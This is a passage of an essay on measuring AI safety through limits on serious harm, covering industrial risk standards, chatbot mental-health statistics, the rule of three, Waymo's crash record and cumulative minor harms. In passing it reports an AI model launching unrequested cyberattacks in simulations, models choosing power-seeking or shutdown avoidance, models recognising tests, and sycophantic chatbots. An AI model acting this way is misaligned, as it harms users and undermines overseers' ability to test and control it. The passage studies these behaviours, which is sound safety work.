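Factories, railways and chemical plants often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It limits how often protective functions can fail, rather than limiting harm directly. One such function is a sensor and valve that shut off a reactor when the pressure gets too high. The standard has four "safety integrity levels". A function that operates only rarely may fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed at the lowest level, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at the highest. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and the highest level allows between 1 in 100 million hours and 1 in a billion.

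The required level depends on how much protection the rest of the plant provides. If pressure gets dangerously high once in ten years and the shut-off fails 1 time in 500, the reactor will explode about once in 5,000 years. That shut-off meets the second level. If an explosion could do more harm, or pressure surged more often, the shut-off would have to meet a higher level. Software complicates this because programming errors, unlike failures of worn valves, don't occur at random. The standard therefore also requires more rigorous development methods at higher levels.

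Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives rough limits on a person's yearly chance of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The highest tolerable risk is 1 in 1,000 for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public when others impose the risk on them for the wider good. Below about 1 in a million, a risk is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. HSE still relies on this framework, according to its current account of how it regulates.

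If the chatbot's serious injuries were deaths, its heavy user's yearly risk of 1 in 550 would exceed both upper limits. The limits are a useful comparison, although HSE didn't write them for services that people choose to use. To keep that user's yearly risk at 1 in 10,000, the chatbot could cause only 1 death in about 18 million conversations. It would still cause 200 deaths a year, compared with 2 if the user's yearly risk were 1 in a million.

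HSE recognises that a low average risk to each person can add up to an unacceptable total, and it also considers who bears the risk. In the late 1990s, a member of the British public had about a 1 in 1.5 million chance each year of dying from the use of gas, which was low enough to be broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were endangering tenants, often young people, to save the cost of simple checks.

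HSE also has a criterion for disasters. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements. Such a criterion matters for AI because copies of a model can fail at the same time. A chatbot that injures 10 people every day has the same average rate as one that injures 3,650 people on one day each year, but the second could overwhelm hospitals.

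Between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, HSE expects whoever creates the risk to keep it as low as is reasonably practicable. This partly addresses a worry Kroll and colleagues raise about error budgets, that a permitted rate of failure becomes an allowance to use up. A chatbot operator within the limit would still have to add an inexpensive database check if it would prevent half the injuries.

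### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

In the 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered whether developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, should adopt numerical limits of this kind. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that cybercrime causes a given amount of damage. Companies more often use capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do a specified thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon.

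Koessler and colleagues thought that risk thresholds were better in principle, because risk is what people ultimately care about, but that nobody could estimate the risks reliably enough. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, similarly requires companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and lets them add risk estimates.

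This seems a sensible compromise, but the public can't tell from a capability threshold how much danger a company is willing to accept. Two companies could set the same threshold even if one would tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and the other only 1 in 100,000.

California's SB 53 also sets a threshold of more than 50 victims but no numerical probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A regulator could borrow HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 years, though HSE says it applies directly only to major industrial installations. The regulator would then have to decide whether the limit covered one model, one company or the whole industry. If ten companies were exactly at the limit, and their risks were independent, the industry could expect a disaster about once in 500 years.

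Kroll and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about such numbers. They warn that organisations often assume that each of several component failures is unlikely, multiply the probabilities together, and ignore the danger because the product is tiny, which gives them a false sense of control. The warning applies especially to AI catastrophes, where there is no accident record to correct a bad estimate. Developers still have reason to publish their estimates, because an explicit guess of 1 in 5,000, along with the assumptions behind it, at least gives critics something to dispute.

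### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI published some of the few available figures on how often people in danger use a popular chatbot. It said that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which is more than a million of its 800 million weekly users. Another 0.07% show possible signs of emergencies such as mania or psychosis, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025).

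OpenAI called the latter cases "extremely rare", and critics replied that they still amount to hundreds of thousands of people. Both are right, since 0.07% of 800 million users is 560,000. These figures include everyone in a hazardous situation, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been suicidal or psychotic without it, and the percentages don't show whether it made them better or worse.

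The unit of a statistic can easily change when someone else reports it. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of *messages* contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported this as 0.05% of *conversations*. Since one conversation can contain many messages, the share of conversations with such signs could be very different from the share of messages.

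OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care. The company says an update reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. It deployed the update on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

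For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, DIGIT gives three measures of the improvement. Outside experts found 39% fewer undesired responses, OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65%, and in a test the model complied with the desired behaviour in 92% of cases. The 8% failure rate on the test may be far from the rate in ordinary use, because developers often choose difficult cases for tests. Applying it to the 560,000 such people a week would give about 45,000 failures, but that is not a reliable estimate.

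Even an accurate rate of undesired responses wouldn't be a rate of harm. Someone might ignore a bad answer, or a friend might step in. To get from responses to harm, one needs at least three quantities:

rate of harm = (share of conversations with someone at risk) × (share of those with a bad response) × (chance that a bad response causes serious harm)

With invented values of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50, the result is 1 in a million. OpenAI tried to reduce the second quantity with its update. Cutting it by 65% would cut the rate of harm by 65% only if the remaining bad responses were, on average, no more dangerous than before. If the update mostly removed clumsy phrasing and left the encouragement of delusions, the benefit would be much smaller. The formula also leaves out any harm from responses that OpenAI considers desirable, which could occur if the company or its experts are wrong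 about what helps.

A large fall in bad responses is some evidence that harm has fallen, and OpenAI can measure responses much more easily than it can find out what happened to users afterwards. But the figures can't establish that ChatGPT meets any limit on serious harm per conversation.

### Absolute and comparative limits

All of these limits are absolute, meaning they don't depend on what a system replaces. A comparative limit requires only that a system do less serious harm than whatever it replaces, so a system can meet it without being safe. But an absolute limit can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose the limit is 0.5 serious injuries in a million conversations, the chatbot causes 1, and the nurses' telephone line would cause 3. The chatbot is unsafe, but at 10 million conversations a day, making everyone call the nurses instead would raise the number of injuries from 10 a day to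 30. People can keep using an unsafe system because it is the best one available, and still call it unsafe as a reminder to look for something better.

Comparisons also depend heavily on what the system is compared with. Habli warns that developers of clinical AI often treat doctors' past performance as the main benchmark, though this may be inappropriate in new or unforeseen situations. The nurses' record might come mostly from adults with minor complaints, while the chatbot's users include parents of sick toddlers. If the chatbot is better than nurses with adults and worse with toddlers, it could do less harm on average while putting toddlers in more danger. A fair comparison would assess the chatbot and the nurses separately for each kind of patient. It would also need a recent record of nurses' performance, which may not exist a few years after the chatbot has replaced them.

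A system with a lower rate of harm can still do more harm in total, because a cheap service attracts more use. If the nurses took 100,000 calls a day, they injured about 2 people a week. The chatbot injures 70 a week, even though its rate is a third of theirs. That might be worthwhile, since most of its users may have had no advice before, but calling the chatbot "safer than nurses" would be misleading.

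Absolute limits usually start as comparisons, which blurs the distinction between the two. Officials derived aviation's limit of 1 in a billion from the accident rate of existing aircraft. HSE defends its limit of 1 in a million partly on the grounds that it is tiny compared with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. Both limits became absolute when regulators kept them fixed.

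HSE's framework suggests how to use both. HSE normally rules out an activity whose risk is above the upper limit, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Below that limit, people may tolerate a risk for the activity's benefits while whoever creates the risk keeps looking for practicable ways to reduce it. For AI, this would mean setting a fixed limit on serious harm for every group of people exposed, and using comparisons to choose between systems that meet it. If no available option meets the limit, as with the chatbot and the nurses, the least harmful one may still be worth using until somebody builds a safe one. Driverless cars are the most prominent test of such comparisons, because human drivers have a long record to compare them with.

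## Testing whether serious harm is rare enough

Once somebody has set a limit on serious harm, they need to test whether a system meets it. Suppose the developer of the health chatbot holds 100,000 test conversations with a new version, and nobody is seriously harmed. If the limit is 1 serious injury in a million conversations, this is weak evidence that the version meets it. A version that caused a serious injury in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, ten times the limit, would still have a 37% chance of causing none in the test.

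### The rule of three

Suppose each conversation has the same probability *p* of causing a serious injury, independently of the others. The chance that *n* conversations pass without an injury is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, one looks for the *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

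*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* harmless trials, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a new version injures fewer than 1 user in a million, a developer needs about 3 million conversations without a serious injury.

The 5% is the chance that a chatbot exactly at the limit passes by luck. A chatbot that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being safe. If developers submitted 99 chatbots at the limit for every harmless one, about 5 of the 99 would pass along with the harmless one, so about 5 of every 6 chatbots that passed would be at the limit.

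A single injury during the test doesn't prove that the chatbot is over the limit, but it raises the number of conversations the developer needs. To show a rate below 1 in a million with 95% confidence, the developer needs:

| Serious injuries during the test | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |

The shortest test often fails safe systems. A chatbot that causes injuries at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million conversations without one. If the test instead lasts 17 million conversations and allows 10 injuries, the same chatbot passes about 77% of the time. The developer should choose the length before starting, because extending the test after every injury until the chatbot passed would raise the chance of passing an unsafe chatbot above 5%.

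These figures also assume that the test involves people who act on the advice. With 10 million conversations a day, the operator could finish the shortest test in about seven hours, but its customers would be the test subjects. If the new version injured 1 user in 1,000, about 3,000 people would be hurt. Releasing the new version in stages limits the harm. If the first 3,000 conversations cause no injuries, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, so a second stage of 30,000 is unlikely to injure many more than 30 people. Testing with simulated patients injures no one, but it measures how often the answers are bad rather than how often people get hurt.

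### Earlier calculations for software and cars

The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied this kind of reasoning to safety-critical software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems* (1993). By the rule of three, showing that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of operation without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand computers.

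They also approached the problem by asking what somebody should expect after a period without failures. For a person who starts with almost no idea of the failure rate and then sees *t* hours of failure-free operation, the chance of another *s* hours without a failure is roughly

*t*/(*t* + *s*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. Its record therefore justifies confidence for only about as long as it has already run, so an airline can't use a few months of tests to establish that a plane will fly safely for decades.

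Testers can start with more confidence if they have other evidence that a system is safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered sources such as experience with similar software, good development methods and mathematical proof, and doubted that any of them could close so large a gap. Proof is the most attractive because it doesn't depend on samples. But *Science of Safe AI* points out that formal verification has serious trouble with large systems and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. "Never gives dangerous medical advice" is such a property, since nobody has a mathematical definition of dangerous advice.

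Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

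### Waymo's record

Ten years later, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has driven nearly 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo still considers this too few miles to detect a difference in deaths, and it reports deaths only as part of a category of crashes in which anyone, inside or outside the car, is seriously injured or killed.

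The method comes from the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which compared Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles with police-reported crashes and state mileage figures for human drivers. Waymo's latest figures extend the comparison to June 2026. The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. The intervals in the last column are calculated from Waymo's figures by a standard method that treats the human rates as exact, so they are slightly too narrow.

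| Crashes involving... | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes with a reported injury. Only 3 involved a serious injury, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes. Waymo's system is therefore involved in some minor harm and, rarely, in serious harm. The figures count crashes regardless of fault, so Waymo may not have caused all 3 of the serious ones. But they leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its behaviour contributed.

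With so few crashes, the upper limit that Waymo can claim with confidence is well above the rate it observed. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles is one per 90 million, but by the 95% standard used in the chatbot's test, Waymo can claim only that the rate is below one per 35 million. If a regulator's limit were one per 50 million miles, Waymo would probably meet it but couldn't yet show that it did.

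The rule of three also helps interpret the results for single cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. This shows only that its rate there is below about 0.35 per million miles, a limit higher than the human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would cover that distance without a serious crash about 15% of the time. Waymo also lists a 100% reduction in Los Angeles, but its cars drove 67.1 million miles there, enough to put the rate below 0.045, well under the human rate of 0.15.

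Whether the comparison is fair depends on the human figures. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for reported injuries. It doesn't do this for serious injuries, which probably makes its advantage there look smaller than it is. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but nobody has mileage data detailed enough to adjust for time of day. The missing adjustment may make Waymo's advantage look larger than it is, or it may make no difference. The cities get almost no snow, so the record can't be used to judge how safely Waymo's cars drive in it.

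The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is the right one for testing whether Waymo makes the roads safer than they are now. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober, attentive friend would want a stricter benchmark, but no public data show how many miles such people drive.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found similar results over a shorter record of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Because companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, the researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They kept only 22% of the 736 crashes they considered from all companies. On this basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers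 and 81% fewer injury crashes.

The second figure almost matches Waymo's own 82%. In both sets of results, Waymo's advantage is smallest for crashes in general and largest for the most serious ones, which is encouraging for a definition of safety that counts only serious harm. But Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS concluded that the current federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

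Waymo uses its crash record to check decisions it has already made, and relies on a separate safety case to decide whether a new version of the software is safe enough to release. The crash record doesn't show that Waymo's cars meet an absolute safety limit, and Waymo doesn't claim that it does.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A developer can't drive 271 million miles, or hold 3 million conversations with real patients, before every release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a way to learn more from a small test. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

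An ordinary test sends each query to a model once and records whether the answer was bad. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a good answer once may get a bad one the next time. Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces a specified behaviour. One way is to send the same query hundreds of times and count how often the behaviour occurs. If the behaviour is an exact piece of text, it takes less computation to read off the probability that the model assigns to that text.

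Two queries that both got harmless answers in a test can carry very different risks. One might produce a dangerous answer 1 time in 1,000 and the other 1 time in a billion. The 1-in-1,000 rate is a warning that a slightly worse query, not included in the test, could produce dangerous answers often.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −ln *Q*(*n*) tends to follow a power law, so it shrinks by about the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold. They estimate this factor from the ten worst queries in the test and use it to forecast *Q*(*n*) for larger *n*.

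Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries about medicines, 1 query in 100 has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. (These numbers are invented.) The values of −ln *Q* are 11.5 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.6. The forecast continues as follows:

| One query in... | −ln *Q* | Chance of a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 11.5 | 0.001% |
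| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.5 | 22% |

The developer saw no query that went wrong more than 1 in 1,000 times, but should expect a million queries to include at least one that goes wrong about a fifth of the time.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. They compared forecasts from small samples with results from much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close.

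A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error was larger still, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, though the errors were mostly on probabilities so small that the absolute error stayed below 0.02. The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries instead of extending the tail.

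Those tests mostly looked for one exact sentence, while a real user could learn the same thing from many different sentences. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers repeatedly and looked for a telling keyword. In three cases out of four, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also tried 100,000 sets of background instructions to see whether any would lead a model to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act.

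Danger can come from many low-risk queries as well as from the worst one. If each of a million queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, about ten dangerous answers will appear, even though no single query looks alarming. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

For the health chatbot, a forecast like this would be useful as an early warning, but it would be weak evidence that injuries are rare enough. If it were off by a factor of ten, it could predict 1 injury in a million conversations when the true rate was 1 in 100,000. The researchers extended their forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude because generating enough queries to check larger forecasts would have cost too much. They also assumed that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. Users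 break that assumption when they change their questions in response to the model's answers, and attackers do so on purpose. The method forecasts only bad answers, so the operator would still have to estimate how many of them lead to injuries.

### Repeated runs of the same task

The difference between one answer and many matters even more for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking appointments or editing records. Two agents can have the same average success rate but fail in different ways. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of completing any task on each attempt, while agent B always completes 90% of tasks and always fails at the other 10%. If a tester gives each agent every task eight times, A succeeds all eight times on 0.9^8, or 43%, of the tasks, compared with 90% for B.

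Tests of agents increasingly measure the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* attempts, often called pass^*k*. τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced this measure in 2024. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues go further and divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 14 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

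If every failure seriously hurts somebody, agents A and B are equally dangerous on average, but B is much easier to make safe. Testing B once on each task reveals every task it can't do, so the operator can block those tasks. When A is tested the same way, it fails on about a tenth of the tasks, but in a second round it fails on mostly different ones.

Like reliability in the engineering sense, consistent success at tasks isn't the same as safety. A developer therefore can't use a high pass^*k* score as evidence that serious harm is rare, and needs to count harmful actions separately over repeated runs.

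The AISI simulations of unrequested cyberattacks show how many runs it can take to observe a harmful behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs. A tester would probably have missed the behaviour in a single run, and would have missed it about half the time in ten runs. The tester would need about 46 runs of that one scenario for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### When a harmless record misleads

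The rule of three assumes independent trials, and test conversations often aren't independent. Suppose the 3 million harmless conversations came from 30,000 people who had 100 each, and the risk depends almost entirely on who is asking, because each person keeps returning to the same illness. The developer then has closer to 30,000 trials than 3 million, and the highest rate of harm compatible with the record rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000.

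A large test can still contain very little evidence about a small group. The heart medicine that comes up in 1 conversation in 100,000 would come up in only about 30 of 3 million. If none of those 30 led to an injury, the rule of three would only put the risk for people who ask about the medicine below 10%, which is too high a limit to reassure them. The developer can easily fix this by making questions about medicines a larger share of the test than they are of real use, if it knows which medicines to worry about. *Science of Safe AI* notes that testers of AI systems lack adequate measures of how much of the range of possible situations a test has covered.

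The people and the software can also change after the test. Waymo pools crashes from all its software versions because each version alone has too few miles. This is reasonable if newer versions are at least as good, and recent miles make up most of the total, but an error in last month's update would barely show in a record of 271 million miles. Developers also update chatbots frequently. Discarding all the old evidence after every small change would make testing impossible, but keeping all of it would assume that the change did no damage, which is partly what the test is meant to check. A compromise is to rerun the questions on which earlier versions did worst and release the new version to a few users first.

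Staged release works less well when harm takes time to appear. A wrong dose can damage someone's kidneys over several weeks. Suppose a new version of the chatbot causes such damage in 1 conversation in 100,000, and the damage takes four weeks to produce symptoms. If the operator releases the version to everyone after one week without reported harm, it will injure about 100 people a day, and some 2,800 people before the first of them falls ill. The operator should therefore continue the first stage until even the slowest serious harm it has reason to expect would have appeared.

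Even harm that has already happened may go uncounted. If the operator hears about only half of all serious injuries, 3 million conversations with no reported serious injuries show only that the rate is below 2 in a million, rather than below 1 in a million. Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s while overconfident operators and regulators discounted the incidents.

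Even careful testers can miss harm if they use a bad measure. In another of Kroll and colleagues' examples, developers built a model to decide which high-risk patients should get extra care, and used past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill each patient was. Black patients in the United States incur lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were specifically worried about bias, but a test that compared the model's predictions with actual costs could have found the predictions accurate.

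Finally, a model may behave well because it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Running more test conversations doesn't help, because a model that recognises the first thousand as tests will probably recognise the next million. Developers can make tests look more like ordinary use, or check samples of real conversations after release. Checking real conversations avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it suffers from what *Science of Safe AI* describes as a lack of "ground truth". During a conversation about a swollen leg, for example, nobody monitoring the chatbot knows whether the user has a blood clot.

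## Occasional, repeated and widespread minor harms

The most common harm the health chatbot does, by far, is wasting people's time. Under the definition based on serious harm, wasted time doesn't affect whether the chatbot is safe. D'Alessandro also allows a safe system to cause some harm, partly because nearly every act carries some risk and partly because occasional mild inconvenience seems compatible with safety. An AI with a rule against any risk of serious harm couldn't tell users to drink more water, since a few have heart conditions that make this dangerous.

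These reasons support different conclusions. The impossibility of avoiding all risk shows only that a usable limit on the probability of harm must be above zero, however grave the harm. D'Alessandro adds that any such limit will be arbitrary and sometimes open to criticism as too high or too low. Tolerance of mild inconvenience is about severity, and seems to apply even when the system could have avoided the inconvenience.

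D'Alessandro leaves open which harms are undue, and the same mild inconvenience can matter a little or a lot. Suppose the chatbot's useless advice typically wastes ten minutes of a user's time. This could happen to someone once, to the same person every day for years, to 200,000 people on the same day, or to someone who is having a stroke.

### Rare harms and dangerous delays

A chatbot that costs one user ten minutes on one occasion can still be safe, as the definition based on serious harm correctly implies. If a single harm of this size made a product unsafe, every kettle that had ever scalded a fingertip would be unsafe, and calling a product "unsafe" would no longer be a useful warning.

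A harm that is minor for most people can be serious for a vulnerable user, so a developer should classify a harm by its effect on the person who suffers it, not by how the average user would react.

The definition also handles the stroke correctly. A ten-minute delay in treatment can cause more brain damage, and lasting brain damage is a serious harm that the chatbot helped to cause. The definition doesn't need to count the lost minutes separately. Suppose 1 in 50,000 of the people who lose ten minutes urgently needs treatment, and the delay leaves half of those patients with a lasting injury. With 200,000 people losing ten minutes each day, the delays lead to 2 serious injuries a day, a fifth of the chatbot's total.

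The operator could easily miss these injuries. Its records would contain many complaints about useless advice, with nothing to indicate which came from people who later went to hospital. So even an operator that thinks wasted time is irrelevant to safety has a good reason to track it.

### Harms that build up in one person

Someone who has five conversations a day with the chatbot gets useless advice about 37 times a year and loses about six hours to it, or nearly 13 days over 50 years. Few people would mind this as much as a lasting injury, so it seems right that the definition excludes it.

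Other minor harms can add up to a serious one. One late night does little damage, but years of poor sleep can make someone ill. The definition can count the illness as a serious harm, but only if the unit of exposure is long enough. If a year of use leaves 1 user in 1,000 severely depressed, no single conversation may have caused the depression, and a count of serious harms per conversation could be zero. A developer whose product people use every day should therefore also state a limit on serious harms per year of use.

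Loneliness is a possible example. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

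On average, participants were very slightly less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, but they socialised slightly less with other people. All nine groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

The result that sounds most alarming is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person started. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so ChatGPT may have made the heavy users lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more.

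The comparisons between groups are better evidence, and the differences were small. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, though less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. People who used either voice ended slightly less lonely than those who used text. The coefficients for these differences in loneliness were 0.04 or less on a scale from 1 to 4. Random assignment doesn't fully protect even these comparisons from bias, because they adjust for the time each person spent, which depended on the group: people with the expressive voice averaged about six minutes a day, and people with text a little over four.

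The trial also provides little evidence about the people one would worry about most. The average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day and the heaviest user for less than 28, so nobody's use was close to that of a teenager who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night. The trial was also too small to detect rare serious harms. Even if none of the 981 participants had suffered one, we could only conclude, by the rule of three, that the monthly rate was below about 0.3%. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025, that could be as many as 2.4 million people seriously harmed each month.

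A later trial studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to affirm whatever their users think. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The rest had no chatbot.

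People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. They didn't spend less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no worse. The groups differed more in how understood they felt by the chatbot relative to other people. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points.

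Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to measure social satisfaction only as an exploratory outcome, so the drop needs confirmation. They chose topics on which flattery was likely to matter, such as whether to end a friendship or neglect sleep. They also used a second round of processing to remove affirming language from the neutral chatbot's answers, so the comparison isn't with an ordinary chatbot. Nobody knows whether the effect would grow or level off after three weeks.

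A drop of 0.19 points isn't a serious harm to anyone who experiences it. But 0.19 is an average, and it would be about the same if everyone lost 0.19 points or if about 1 person in 20 lost 4 points and nobody else lost any. The second case might well include some serious harms. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI, which makes the second case somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out.

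Sycophancy can also affect people who never use a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophantic answers made participants less willing to repair a conflict with another person. These answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If a user decides not to apologise to a friend, the friend is harmed too, though usually only in a minor way.

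### Ten minutes from each of 200,000 people

If 200,000 users a day lose ten minutes each, they lose 2 million minutes, or about 3.8 years of human time, every day. In three weeks this adds up to an 80-year life. It would be terrible for one person to lose 80 years, but here the loss is spread across many people who each lose ten minutes.

Philosophers disagree about whether many small harms can add up to something as bad as one great harm. An influential example is the Harmless Torturers, from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer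 makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Sanchez (2014) quotes the example in *Harrassment, Racism, & “Harmless Torturers”* and considers it useful because it seems to apply to so many situations.

The torturers are clearly still doing something wrong, and Parfit offers two explanations. One is that a harm can be real even if the victim can't perceive it, so each torturer does many tiny harms that add up to a lot. The other is that what they do as a group is wrong. *Defence Against Parfit’s Torturers* (2021) quotes him as writing that the torturers "together impose great suffering on a thousand victims", which he thinks is true even if no single torturer hurts anyone.

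Shrader-Frechette (1987) objects that Parfit, in arguing for imperceptible harms, treats pain as the standard example of harm and assumes that comparisons of pain are transitive. The second assumption is questionable because a victim might find each setting of a pain-inflicting machine no worse than the one before, yet find the thousandth much worse than the first. Lost time doesn't raise this difficulty, because a clock can measure ten seconds even if nobody notices losing them.

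A definition of AI safety based on serious harm can miss minor harms that add up to a serious one. Suppose a thousand apps each keep a teenager awake ten seconds longer every night. Together they deprive her of nearly three hours of sleep a night, and she eventually becomes ill. Each app could pass a test for serious harm, because removing it alone would give her back only ten seconds. Testers would have to assess the apps together to find the problem. A thousand apps is an exaggeration, but a handful that each take half an hour could have the same effect.

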